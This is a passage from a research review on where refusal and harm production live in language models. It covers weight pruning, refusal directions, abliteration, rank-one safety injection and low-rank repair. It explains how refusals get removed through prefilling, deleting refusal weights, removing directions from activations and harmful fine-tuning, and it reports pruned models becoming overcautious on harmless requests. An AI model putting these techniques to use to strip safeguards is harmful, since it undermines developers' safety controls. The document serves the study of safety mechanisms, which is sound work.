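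They first removed refusals from each model and collected its answers to 412 harmful requests. They then scored every weight with a variant of SNIP that keeps the sign:

I(W) = average of W · ∂L/∂W over the harmful answers.

Setting a weight W to zero changes the loss on a harmful answer by roughly −W · ∂L/∂W. If the weight's score is W · ∂L/∂W, a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.02 scores −0.01. Deleting it would raise the loss by about 0.01 and make the harmful answer less likely. Weights with negative scores therefore support harmful answers, while those with positive scores suppress them. Wei and colleagues used the absolute value of the score, which does not distinguish between the two.

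Like Wei and colleagues, they spared the weights that scored highest on ordinary instructions, which they call the preservation set. They used the absolute value of those scores because a weight that strongly affects utility in either direction is worth keeping. This left about 0.0005 to 0.001 percent of each model's parameters to delete. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 0.001 percent is about 80,000 weights.

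A refusal doesn't show whether the model could have complied. The tests therefore bypassed refusals by starting the model's answer with a few compliant words (prefilling), by deleting refusal weights, or by doing both. A classifier rated each answer from 0 to 1 for willingness and useful detail, so gibberish scored low.

With both attacks combined, deleting the weights could cut the harm score by 82 to 95 percent while lowering trivia accuracy by at most 0.05. But the test requests came from the same dataset as the ones used to find the weights. In another test of the combined attack, apparently on held-out requests, the pruned models had harm scores of 0.35 (Llama), 0.13 (Qwen-14B) and 0.46 (Qwen-32B). The unpruned Llama scored 0.67, so deleting the weights cut its harm score by only about half.

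Results also varied across other attacks. Deletion reduced harm scores by more than 99 percent in all three models against translated requests combined with a role-play prompt. Llama's score fell only from 0.43 to 0.24 against a prompt with 256 invented examples of an assistant complying, and it didn't fall at all with 16 examples. The models could still refuse in these tests, so part of any reduction may come from extra refusals.

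The weights also seem to help produce more than one kind of harmful answer. Orgad and colleagues identified the weights using requests from only one category, such as malware, and excluded any request that also belonged to the category they would test. Deleting these weights substantially reduced harmful answers about other subjects, such as hate speech and physical harm. The weights identified for different harms overlapped considerably with each other, but hardly at all with those identified for trivia questions. The deleted weights therefore probably support something harmful answers have in common, rather than knowledge of malware in particular.

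Deleting other weights helps to show how specific the effect is. Deleting random weights, matched for size and for their place in the network, changed neither harm nor utility. This is a weak test, because removing so few random weights has almost no effect on a large model. Deleting the next-highest-scoring weights is a stronger test. This reduced harmful answers, but less than deleting the top set did, especially in the Qwen models under the combined attack. The ranking is therefore informative, although the top set has no sharp boundary.

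For the third control, Orgad and colleagues used the same method to find weights responsible for factual knowledge. Deleting these weights reduced trivia accuracy and harmful answers roughly in proportion. They conclude that the separation they found is a property of harm production, not of their method. However, a detailed harmful answer requires factual knowledge, while a trivia answer requires no willingness to help with harm, so we would expect some of this asymmetry anyway. A narrow harmless behavior, such as writing poetry, would have been a fairer control.

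The models kept most of their utility after the deletion. Trivia accuracy fell from 0.68 to 0.64 in Llama and from 0.69 to 0.65 in Qwen-14B, and instruction following declined most. But the models became overcautious about harmless requests near forbidden subjects, a problem that standard benchmarks would miss. Llama's refusal rate on harmless requests for financial advice rose from 2.3 to 70.1 percent. Qwen-14B still answered most of these requests, but the share of its replies containing an apology rose from zero to 73 percent.

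### Damaging one ability and sparing the other

Neuropsychologists call it a double dissociation when one injury impairs ability A but spares B, and another does the reverse. A single dissociation is weaker evidence, because A might be more fragile than B. Orgad and colleagues report a double dissociation between refusing and producing harm.

| Deleted weights | Harm score | Refusal rate | Explaining harm (1–5) | Detecting harm |
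|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B: none | 0.55 | 85% | 4.6 | 98.5% |
| Llama-8B: harm production | 0.04 | 99% | 4.2 | 84% |
| Llama-8B: refusal | 0.73 | 6% | 3.0 | 80% |
| Qwen-14B: none | 0.17 | 100% | 5.0 | 99.5% |
| Qwen-14B: harm production | 0.00 | 100% | 3.9 | 89% |
| Qwen-14B: refusal | 0.78 | 4% | 3.7 | 81.5% |

The refusal rates are for plain requests. For the other columns, the tests used prefilling on the models that could still refuse.

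Refusing and complying are opposite responses to the same request, so a rise in one usually lowers the other. The strongest evidence that they are separate functions therefore comes from the combined attack, in which harmful answers remained rarer even after the researchers also deleted the refusal weights.

The low overlap between weight sets is weaker evidence of separate functions than it looks. Orgad and colleagues compared the sets for producing, refusing, explaining and detecting harm, and every pair had an intersection over union below 0.033. For two sets of equal size, that means sharing at most about 6 percent of their members. However, the signed method failed to remove refusals when it used examples of refusals, so they chose as refusal weights those with the most positive scores on harmful answers. The harm-production weights came from the negative end of the same scale, so these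 two sets could not overlap.

They also removed refusals with Wei and colleagues' method, which deletes about 2,600 times as many weights and has similar effects. They report an overlap of only 0.02 percent between the two sets of deleted weights. If this figure is intersection over union, it could not exceed about 0.04 percent because the sets differ so much in size, and 0.02 percent would mean that roughly half of the smaller set lies inside the larger one.

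Recognition is only partly separate from the other two abilities. After harm-production weights were deleted, Llama judged 32 percent of harmless requests harmful, up from 2 percent. The pruned models also refused nearly every request to explain why something was harmful, and could do so only when the start of their answer was written for them (prefilling). Deleting refusal weights damaged explanation more. After Wei and colleagues' larger deletion, for example, Qwen-14B wrote that a request about software piracy was harmful because the phrase "pirate software" is ambiguous.

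The search for weights used to detect harmful requests gave poor results. Deleting more weights in Llama reduced detection, trivia accuracy and coherent writing together. Orgad and colleagues report that a deletion in Qwen-14B was selective, but the pruned model answered "no" to nearly every request, harmful or not. Deleting a general tendency to answer "yes" would have the same effect. The model's average on a set of reasoning tests, some of which ask yes-or-no questions, also fell from 0.66 to 0.51.

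Orgad and colleagues then tested whether deleting weights in only a short run of layers would be enough. For refusal, using weights from Wei and colleagues' much larger set, deletion in five to seven consecutive layers, or 11 to 16 percent of each model's layers, had the same effect as deletion throughout the network. For harm production, they had to delete weights in half of Llama's layers, and in the Qwen models even half was not enough. Harm production thus depends on very few weights scattered over much of the network, while refusal involves far more weights but fails after damage to a narrow band of layers. Which function is more localized depends on whether we count weights or layers.

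### Recognition when refusal weakens

Asking a model whether a request is harmful can fail for reasons unrelated to recognition, as Qwen's answers suggest. Probes on the activations avoid this problem. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 variants of eight chat models by fine-tuning them on harmless data such as general instructions and mathematics problems. In 84 of these variants, the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose by at least 10 percentage points.

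Cao and colleagues trained linear probes on the original models to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied them unchanged to the variants. These probes work on a variant only if it still represents harmfulness in much the same way as the original model, whereas a new probe trained on each variant might have found the information in a different place.

At the last token of the request, the old probes worked in every variant. A random harmful request scored higher than a random harmless one at least 99.87 percent of the time, even in a variant that answered 91.7 percent of harmful requests. But slightly later, at the end of the fixed text between the request and the answer, the probes missed a median of 39 percent of harmful requests at their original threshold in the variants with weaker refusals. Across all variants, the more harmful requests a model answered, the less its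 activations at this point separated harmful from harmless requests (rank correlation −0.87).

As with the earlier probes on attention heads, this doesn't show that the model uses the information. The harmful and harmless requests also came from different datasets, so the probes may have relied partly on style. The pattern held for requests from new sources, although the probes were weaker on them from the start.

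Models seem to learn to recognize harmful requests before any safety training. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) compared 18 base models with their chat versions. Probes could already detect harmful requests in the base models, and chat training did not consistently improve detection. To study refusal, they measured how far each module's output shifts a model toward typical refusal words and away from typical compliance words, and how much larger this shift is for harmful requests. The contribution of the MLP blocks rose from base to chat version in all 18 pairs. The median share of positive contributions that came from the last quarter of the layers rose from 23 to 64 percent.

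Information about harm, by contrast, was easiest to read in the outputs of early attention layers. Changing attention outputs shifted the refusal signal, and resetting the later MLP outputs to their original values removed much of this shift. This supports the earlier suggestion that refusal depends on a chain of attention and MLP layers. The narrow bands in Orgad and colleagues' experiment all lie before the last quarter of the network, so deletion there may interrupt the chain before the MLP blocks write most of the refusal signal.

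Refusal may also depend on only part of what a model recognizes. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) swapped activations between paired requests in OLMo-3-7B. Swapping a single harm-related direction affected refusal about as much as swapping a larger set of moral directions, but the model's moral judgments changed more as more directions were swapped. The causal test covered 42 pairs in one model, and a follow-up check on Llama-3.1-8B gave a different result.

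### What alignment training changes

Orgad and colleagues argue that alignment training makes harm production separable. As evidence, they measured how much of the harm score they could remove from successive checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, while losing at most 0.10 in trivia accuracy.

| Training stage | Harm removed, with prefilling | Harm removed, with refusals also disabled |
|---|---|---|
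| Pretraining | 47.1% | Not tested |
| Mid-training | 54.7% | Not tested |
| Long-context training | 77.6% | Not tested |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| Preference training | 98.0% | 94.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 95.6% |

After supervised fine-tuning, the apparent reduction shrank when the model could not refuse, so much of it came from extra refusals. After preference training, in which the model learns to favor one of two answers, deletion impaired the model's underlying ability to produce harmful content. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which learned to follow instructions without explicit safety training, reached only 39.7 percent on the same test. Separability also increased with model size. The method failed in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and worked best in the models with 14 and 32 billion.

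This is suggestive, but every stage adds more than safety training, and Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that they lack a controlled experiment. The pretrained Qwen models don't fit the simple pattern, because deletion with prefilling could already reduce their harm scores by more than 90 percent. Those models sometimes refuse, so their pretraining data may have included examples of aligned behavior.

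The deleted weights don't seem to store the harmful knowledge. Fine-tuning the pruned models on 30 harmful examples restored much of their ability to produce harmful answers. Thirty examples could hardly teach everything the test requests call for, so most of the knowledge presumably survived the pruning. But the recovery was only partial. A judge model rated the new answers as less useful to a malicious user, and some were laid out like harmful answers but had little usable content.

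Orgad and colleagues claim that the weights are necessary but not sufficient for producing harm. When they kept only these weights and set all others to zero, the model collapsed. Almost any set this small would fail that test, because producing any text requires far more of the network.

The same method also reduced emergent misalignment, a broader problem than failing to refuse, in which fine-tuning on one kind of bad advice makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. When a sparse set of weights was deleted before training on bad medical, sports or financial advice, the model still learned to give the bad advice but misbehaved less on other subjects. Deleting weights found in one of these domains often worked for another. Deleting the weights behind harmful answers had a much smaller and less consistent effect, so emergent misalignment and harmful answers seem to depend largely on different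 parts of the network.

### Training only a refusal circuit

*SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang et al., 2026) came closer to testing sufficiency, though for refusal instead of harm production. Base models already refuse some harmful requests, and Yu and colleagues searched for the neurons (rows of the MLP matrices) responsible. Their search learns an on-off switch for each neuron, favoring a small set that produces refusals when every other MLP neuron is off and whose removal makes the network comply. The attention layers stay on throughout.

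In Llama-3-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, the search found circuits containing less than 1 percent of the neurons. With only its circuit active, each model refused all 50 harmful test requests, whereas the intact models refused 16 to 48 percent. But the test contained no harmless requests, and the search didn't penalize refusing them, so a circuit that refused every request would also score 100 percent. The result therefore shows that the circuits can produce refusals, but not that they can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

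Switching the circuit off in the full model raised attack success from 48 to 91 percent in Llama and from 33 to 89 percent in Qwen. Switching off the same number of random neurons made almost no difference in Llama but raised Qwen's rate to 64 percent, so more than half of the effect in Qwen could reflect general damage. Mistral's rate rose from 42 to 88 percent, but the version tested had already been through instruction training, so this result can't show what exists before that training.

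Repeated searches on the same model found different circuits. Their average intersection over union was 0.26, which means that two circuits of equal size shared about 41 percent of their neurons. This overlap is far above chance, but many of the neurons in any one circuit are evidently replaceable.

Yu and colleagues then trained the models on refusals while changing only the weights of the circuit's neurons. They compared this with training an equal number of random neurons and with ordinary LoRA. The table gives the attack success rates, averaged over four runs for the random neurons and the circuit.

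| Model | Before training | Random neurons | Circuit neurons | Ordinary LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 50.3% | 20.3% | 5.5% | 17.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 34.0% | 19.8% | 11.3% | 0.6% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 39.6% | 12.6% | 5.4% | 0.6% |

Training the circuit worked better than training random neurons in all three models, so location matters. But training random neurons still produced about 60 to 80 percent of the circuit's improvement, which means that training can add a good deal of refusal almost anywhere. Xie and colleagues' training experiment with shared safety neurons lacked this comparison.

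The circuit-trained models also refused fewer harmless requests than the LoRA models did (1.6 percent against 18.8 percent in Llama). Training random neurons kept this figure low too, at 2.8 percent, so the benefit seems to come mostly from changing fewer weights. However, circuit training was less effective than LoRA against harmful requests worded to resemble harmless ones. It lowered attack success in Llama from 64.5 percent to 62 percent, while LoRA lowered it to 50.5 percent.

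### Masked safety in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and training them to do so often weakens their refusals. Li, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, argue that this training masks safety behavior without erasing it. They studied two small DeepSeek-R1 models, one built on Llama and one on Qwen, which gave harmful answers to 33 and 45 percent of the requests in a standard test. Adding examples of refusals to the prompt lowered these rates to 17 and 23 percent but also lowered both models' mathematics scores by 11 points.

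They then used Wanda scores to find weights that matter for reasoning but not for safe answers, and deleted them. Harmful answers became much less common, while deleting a random 20 percent of the weights had little effect. Since deletion adds no new weights, the result suggests that the model had kept the ability to respond safely.

However, Li, Si and colleagues used safety data to choose which weights to delete. Their search protected weights that mattered for safe answers to one set of harmful requests, and the final test reused requests from that set. They chose how much to delete by looking at results on the other test set. They also report no utility scores for the pruned models, so the lower rate of harmful answers may mean that the models became less able to write such answers, not more inclined to refuse.

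They next trained small LoRA adapters that moved the original models' activations on harmful requests toward those of the pruned models. Harmful answers fell to 0 and 1 percent on the standard test, and mathematics scores dropped by only a point. Refusal and reasoning can therefore coexist. But training the adapters is a form of safety training, so the result doesn't prove that the old behavior was dormant. Li, Si and colleagues also note that R1 models of this kind did not start from safety-trained models. The deletion may have uncovered something closer to the weak refusals that Yu and colleagues found in base models.

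Studies using other methods also support masking. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) identifies attention heads that suppress refusal in reasoning models, and reports that switching off 3 percent of heads brought harmful outputs below 10 percent. Weng and colleagues found that in six Qwen reasoning models, harmfulness stays readable throughout the chain of thought, but the MLP blocks write little refusal until the answer begins. If something suppresses refusal at that point, a model could represent a request as harmful throughout its reasoning and still comply.

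## Refusal directions in activations and what they say about weights

The experiments described so far involved deleting or retraining weights. Arditi and colleagues changed the activations instead. In their 13 chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, removing one direction from the activations stopped refusals and adding it caused them. This result is much tidier than those of the weight searches, but it doesn't show that safety training made one simple change to the weights. Later work has also complicated the claim that refusal depends on a single direction.

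### A difference of averages

At a given layer, a token's activations are a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi and colleagues averaged the points for a set of harmful requests and for a set of harmless ones, then subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. The subtraction mostly cancels what the two sets have in common, such as being short instructions in English. The result is an arrow from the harmless average to the harmful one, and its direction is the refusal direction.

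Suppose there are only two dimensions, the harmful average is (5, 6) and the harmless average is (2, 2). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so dividing by 5 gives the unit direction r = (0.6, 0.8). Adding (3, 4) to the harmless average turns it into the harmful one.

Removing the direction r means subtracting each activation's component along it, so an activation x becomes x − r(rᵀx). The harmful average has a component of 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 6 = 7.8 along r, and the harmless average has a component of 2.8. Subtracting these components leaves (0.32, −0.24) in both cases. The two averages always coincide after the removal because they differ only along r. Individual requests can still differ in other directions, so the removal does not necessarily erase everything the model represents about harm.

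Removing the direction did little damage to the models' other abilities. In the largest model of each family, scores on tests of knowledge, science and mathematics changed by at most 1.5 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues point out that this test covers misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to subjects models refuse.

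The direction seems less necessary for refusal when the model has a system prompt. With the direction blocked, the three Llama 2 models gave harmful answers to 61 to 80 percent of test requests without a system prompt, but to only 4 to 23 percent with their default one, which contains safety guidelines. In three Qwen models, the system prompt made little difference. Llama 2 therefore seems to have another refusal mechanism that the system prompt can activate, much as Marbut and colleagues found in mixture-of-experts models.

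Some evidence also suggests that models use the direction when nobody is intervening. In the smallest Qwen model, Arditi and colleagues added a string optimized to break refusals. The eight attention heads that wrote most strongly to the refusal direction then attended to this string instead of the harmful request, and activations along the direction fell to about the level of harmless requests. Arditi and colleagues tested only one string in one model for this analysis. They call their work an "existence proof" and add that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal.

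### From a direction to a weight change

The removal can be built into the weights. If a matrix W writes Wx to the residual stream, subtracting the component along r gives Wx − r(rᵀWx), which is the output of a different matrix,

W′ = W − r(rᵀW).

The change is the column r times the row rᵀW, so it has rank one. For example, let W have rows (1, 2) and (3, 1), with r = (0.6, 0.8) as before. Then rᵀW is (3, 2), and the matrix to subtract from W has rows (1.8, 1.2) and (2.4, 1.6), so all four entries of W change.

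In a matrix W with 4,096 rows and columns, the change alters nearly all of the 16.8 million entries, although 8,192 numbers are enough to describe it. The edit is therefore low in rank but, unlike Wei and colleagues' set of weights, not sparse. It is also small. If W writes equally strongly in every direction, the squared entries of the change add up to about 0.02 percent of the total for W. The edit matches the original intervention only if it covers every matrix that writes to the stream, since any matrix left out could write the direction back in.

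The edit also doesn't show which weights safety training changed. The formula can block any direction, regardless of why the model uses it. For example, an MLP block reads from the residual stream through one matrix and writes to it through another. Suppose a base model already has a neuron that writes the refusal direction when active, and safety training changes only the reading matrix, so that harmful requests now activate this neuron. Of these two matrices, the edit changes only the writing matrix, so training and the edit would both control refusal but change different weights.

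Real models may be somewhat like this. Yu and colleagues' base models already refused some harmful requests, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* cites a 2024 study by Kissane and colleagues in which refusal directions from chat models carried over to base models. If so, safety training probably strengthens mechanisms formed during pretraining. Ponkshe and colleagues found that harmful and harmless requests activate overlapping subspaces. This is compatible with a refusal direction, because two sets of activations can vary along the same dimensions and still have different averages along one of them.

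### Is there only one?

A difference of averages yields only one direction, even if there are several to find. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used optimization to search for directions that control refusal and have little effect on harmless answers. Removing the directions they found lowered TruthfulQA scores about 40 percent less than removing the difference of averages did. Some of the side effects that Arditi and colleagues saw therefore came from an imprecise direction.

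Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for regions of directions that control refusal. Each region is a cone, made up of every combination of a few perpendicular directions that uses no negative amounts. In two dimensions, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) give the upper right quarter of the plane. The combination (−1, 1) is excluded because it would push toward refusal along one axis and away from it along the other. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. But as the dimension grew, more of the directions sampled from a cone controlled refusal poorly, especially in small models.

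Several refusal directions could still act on one mechanism, even if they are perpendicular. Removing one of two perpendicular directions leaves the other untouched at that layer, but later layers are nonlinear and can mix the two. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing either of two perpendicular refusal directions weakened the other in later layers.

They therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence, which two directions meet if removing either one leaves the other's cosine similarity with the activations unchanged at every layer. They found several directions that nearly met this condition and still controlled refusal, though each new one was generally less effective than the one before. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions together raised the attack success rate further, and removing four or more raised it higher than removing the difference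 of averages did. Removing several differences of averages, taken from different layers, did not produce this gain.

An optimizer can find mechanisms that the model hardly uses, as Wang and Veitch's edits to random attention heads showed. Wollschläger and colleagues partly addressed this by optimizing text to suppress the first independent direction. This text stopped the model from refusing 36 percent of the time, so inputs can influence that direction, but ordinary refusals may not depend on it much. Wollschläger and colleagues also trained all their directions toward the same example answers, which may have kept them from finding more distinct mechanisms.

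Blocking five directions takes a rank-five change to each weight matrix, which is still low-rank. But if r and s are perpendicular directions, the weight changes r(rᵀW) and s(sᵀW) are also perpendicular. Two edits can therefore both reduce refusals without overlapping as weight changes, in which case they can't both identify the single place where safety is stored.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* also tested whether a single direction controls refusal, using directions for 11 categories of refusal. Adding any of them made models refuse more requests of every kind. At the strengths reported for Gemma 2, the model refused at least 92 percent of the requests it should refuse, but also at least 93 percent of harmless ones. Removing the direction for safety refusals had a more selective effect. Refusals on safety grounds fell sharply, but the models still declined roughly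 30 to 50 percent of requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. Adding a direction is evidently a weak test, since many directions can produce the same response.

Some differences between refusal directions concern the wording of refusals. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features, only a few of them active at once. In Gemma 2 9B, removing 250 features cut refusals of harmful requests from 100 to 55 percent and left refusals of questions about the model itself at 100 percent. Removing a different 250 cut refusals of questions about the model to 35 percent and left refusals of harmful requests at 95 percent. A judge model found that the second deletion mostly turned formal refusals into polite deflections, and the model disclosed little more than before, so these results do not clearly show a double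 dissociation.

### What safety training moves

All these directions describe a model after training. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, studied the effect of training more directly by comparing activations before and after it. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse a range of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) and fitted a linear map from the old activations to the new ones. This map would be the identity matrix if training had changed nothing, so they subtracted the identity matrix from it. They then used a singular value decomposition of the difference to rank the patterns in the old activations by how much training shifted them.

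In the first ten layers, supervised fine-tuning shifted activations along essentially one direction. The number of directions then rose, peaking around layer 20. The leading direction in the later layers predicted refusal well, and removing it eliminated the refusals the model had learned. Smaller directions responded to particular features of jailbreaks, such as a fictional setting or a mention of ChatGPT. One responded to prompts that combine an imaginary scenario with an instruction to begin "Sure, I'm happy to help". When that direction was removed, the model stopped refusing one type of jailbreak but still refused the others.

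Pan and colleagues also searched the first 100 directions in each layer for the one that best predicted refusal. The directions they found were nearly at right angles to the usual refusal direction. We shouldn't make too much of this, because their directions identify which activations training shifted, not where it shifted them. Still, the direction that best separates harmful from harmless requests in a trained model is a poor guide to what training changed. The study is also narrow, because the model had already had safety training and the new training only taught it to refuse more jailbreaks.

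### Harmfulness has its own direction

Arditi and colleagues were right to be unsure what their direction represents. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined harmful requests that models answer and harmless requests that they refuse. Activations at the last token of the request grouped by whether the request was harmful, while those at the end of the fixed text that follows it grouped by whether the model was going to refuse. The two positions yield two directions, and adding either one makes a model refuse harmless requests.

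To separate harmfulness from refusal, Zhao and colleagues gave the model a harmless request, then asked it to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether the request could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The first result is strong evidence that the two directions differ, because the model became more affirmative and a push toward refusal should do the opposite. The second result is weaker evidence because refusals often begin with words like "No", so the push toward refusal may itself have kept the answer the same.

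Harmfulness directions also varied more between kinds of harm than refusal directions did. Some jailbreaks, and fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests, weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal strong. These results agree with Cao and colleagues' probes and with the separate sets of weights that Orgad and colleagues found for refusing and for producing harm. *HARC* (2026) treats the separation as a weakness and proposes a fine-tuning method to repair it by coupling the two directions.

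A direction can also be useful for monitoring a model without controlling its behavior. Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026) found in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction* that a simple linear classifier on one layer can separate safe from unsafe content across many subjects and languages. As with the probes on attention heads, the model's refusals may not depend on the information the classifier uses.

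### When the model reasons first

Reasoning models add a complication because they read the text they write. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) took 100 harmful requests that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B refuses and pushed the model's activations away from refusal under several conditions.

| Push away from refusal | Reasoning before the answer | Refusals reversed |
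|---|---|---|
| Yes | Original, kept fixed | 39% |
| Yes | None | 70% |
| Yes | Rewritten under the push | 94% |
| No | Rewritten earlier under the push | 48% |

The push worked much better once the original reasoning was gone, so that reasoning had helped to sustain the refusal. In the last row, swapping in different reasoning reversed almost half of the refusals, even with the weights and activations left alone. Part of what keeps this model refusing is therefore in the text it has already written, and a search for only a direction or only a set of weights would miss it. Yang and colleagues tested only one model, and they did not check which sentences in the reasoning were responsible.

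### Effects on other behavior

The refusal direction does not seem to be entirely specific to refusal. Moving activations along unrelated directions seems to affect refusal somewhat, and blocking the refusal direction seems to somewhat affect other behavior.

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) added directions for traits such as flattery, openness and self-awareness to the activations of six models. Depending on the trait, the success rate of simple jailbreaks rose by up to 57 percentage points or fell by up to 50. In five of the six models, the overlap between a trait's direction and the refusal direction explained at least 85 percent of the variation in this effect. In the smallest, Qwen 2.5 3B, it explained almost none. Removing the overlapping part from the trait directions reduced their effect on jailbreaks, so the overlap is probably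 a cause of that effect.

Overlap is only part of the explanation, however. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, studied how models decline questions they can't answer, such as those that rest on a false premise. They found a direction for this that only partly aligned with the refusal direction. Pushing activations against it made three models answer 72 to 100 percent of harmful requests. Removing the part that overlapped with the refusal direction weakened the effect in two of the models but eliminated it in none. In two models the push was about two thirds as long as a typical activation, large enough to disturb much besides abstention.

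The weight edit also has side effects. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compared two mixture-of-experts models, Gemma and Qwen, with published versions that had the refusal direction removed. The models predicted whether Polish shares would rise or fall in the coming week, a task none of them refused. Given identical evidence, the edited Gemma predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the edited Qwen 7.4 points more often. Stated confidence fell slightly in Gemma and rose in Qwen. The comparison has no control with some other direction removed, so any edit of this size might shift such close calls. But most claims that the edit does not harm utility rest on standard benchmarks of knowledge and mathematics, which would not have revealed this change.

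### Adding refusal to the weights

If a rank-one change to each matrix can block refusals, a similar change might strengthen them. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, tested this with Rank-One Safety Injection (ROSI). They compute a safety direction s as a difference of averages and change every matrix that writes to the residual stream to

W′ = W + α s w̄ᵀ,

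where w̄ is the average of the rows of W and α sets the strength. No training is involved.

For an input x, the change adds α(w̄ᵀx) along s, where w̄ᵀx is the average of the numbers in the layer's original output. If α is 0.1 and that output is (3, 4), the change adds 0.35. If the output is (−3, 1), the average is −1 and the change adds −0.1, which pushes away from refusal. Abu Shairah and colleagues describe the method as amplifying safety, but the amount added doesn't depend on how strongly the layer was already writing the safety direction. The change acts on harmless requests as well as harmful ones, and the formula doesn't guarantee that it pushes toward refusal, so whether it helps has to be tested.

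The table shows five of the nine aligned models tested, before and after the edit. The last column is the attack success rate on one collection of jailbreaks.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Jailbreak success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi 6B | 81.3% → 99.5% | 99.6% → 97.7% | 89.4% → 44.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 79.5% → 92.7% | 99.2% → 95.9% | 18.7% → 7.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 90.4% → 99.3% | 98.6% → 91.4% | 91.8% → 58.8% |
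| Qwen 2.5 7B | 95.8% → 100% | 100% → 99.0% | 90.7% → 36.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.2% → 99.1% | 99.6% → 99.6% | 14.8% → 1.8% |

Five of the nine models already refused more than 98 percent of plain harmful requests, so the jailbreak results are more informative. The gains on jailbreaks are large, although several models still complied with more than a third of the attacks. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, changed by no more than 0.6 points. TruthfulQA scores rose in all nine models, by 0.7 to 2.9 points, whereas they fell when Arditi and colleagues removed the direction. This suggests that the direction represents a more general caution as well as refusal.

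Abu Shairah and colleagues argue that the smallest models gain more in refusals than they lose in helpfulness, but whether they do depends on how common harmful requests are. If 100 of 10,000 requests were harmful, the edited Qwen 0.5B would refuse about 9 more harmful requests and about 710 more harmless ones. The larger models lose much less helpfulness, with a drop of 1 percentage point or less in those with 7 billion parameters or more.

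They also report that the edit restores refusals in the Dolphin models, whose developers had fine-tuned them to ignore safety. This is a harder test than strengthening a model that already refuses, but it doesn't show that the edit can add safety to a model that never had any. The safety direction comes from the edited model's own activations, and the edit works only because later layers still turn that direction into a refusal.

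## Low-rank subspaces of weight change

ROSI's edits come from activations, so they don't show what safety training did to the weights. Other researchers have studied whether the part of the weight change that matters for safety has low rank. One group repaired damaged models using at most a few dozen directions per matrix. Another searched five models for a subspace that affects safety and little else, and found none.

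### Repair from a single example

The strongest positive result comes from Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*. They damaged aligned models by fine-tuning them on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers. They then trained each damaged model on one example, a question about bypassing security checks followed by a short refusal. The table shows the attack success rates.

| Model | Original | After harmful fine-tuning | After one refusal |
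|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

The repair barely reduced utility. A Llama model trained to write database queries on data that included harmful examples scored 97.3 on that task before the repair and 97.1 after. A single refusal also repaired models damaged with 1,000 harmful examples. Some refusals worked better than others. In Llama 2, a refusal about malware left attack success at 16.4 percent, while three more general refusals brought it to 0.3 percent or less.

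To explain why so little training is enough, Zhang and colleagues examined the gradient of the loss on safety examples. For each weight matrix, this gradient is a matrix of the same shape, and moving the weights against it makes the refusals more likely. A singular value decomposition splits it into rank-one pieces. The cumulative energy ratio is the share of the squared size that the k largest pieces hold:

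CER(k) = (σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …).

The top 20 pieces held 86 percent in Llama 2 and 92 to 95 percent in the other three models. Zhang and colleagues then changed the damaged models using only the top pieces. They report that fewer than 20 pieces restored safety to its original level, though in their appendix they describe recovery as nearly complete with 50.

These numbers are directions per matrix. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers with seven such matrices each, so 20 directions per matrix make 4,480 rank-one pieces spread across the network. The change is low-rank, since each matrix allows 4,096 directions, but it alters nearly every weight in those matrices.

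Some of the concentration also comes from how gradients are computed. Each token adds a rank-one term to a matrix's gradient, so the gradient from a 40-token example has a rank of at most 40, whatever the example is about. In Llama 2, 5 percent of the energy lies outside the top 100 directions, so the measured gradients probably involve more than 40 tokens. Zhang and colleagues call the concentration of safety gradients the highest, but they give no figures for gradients from harmless examples.

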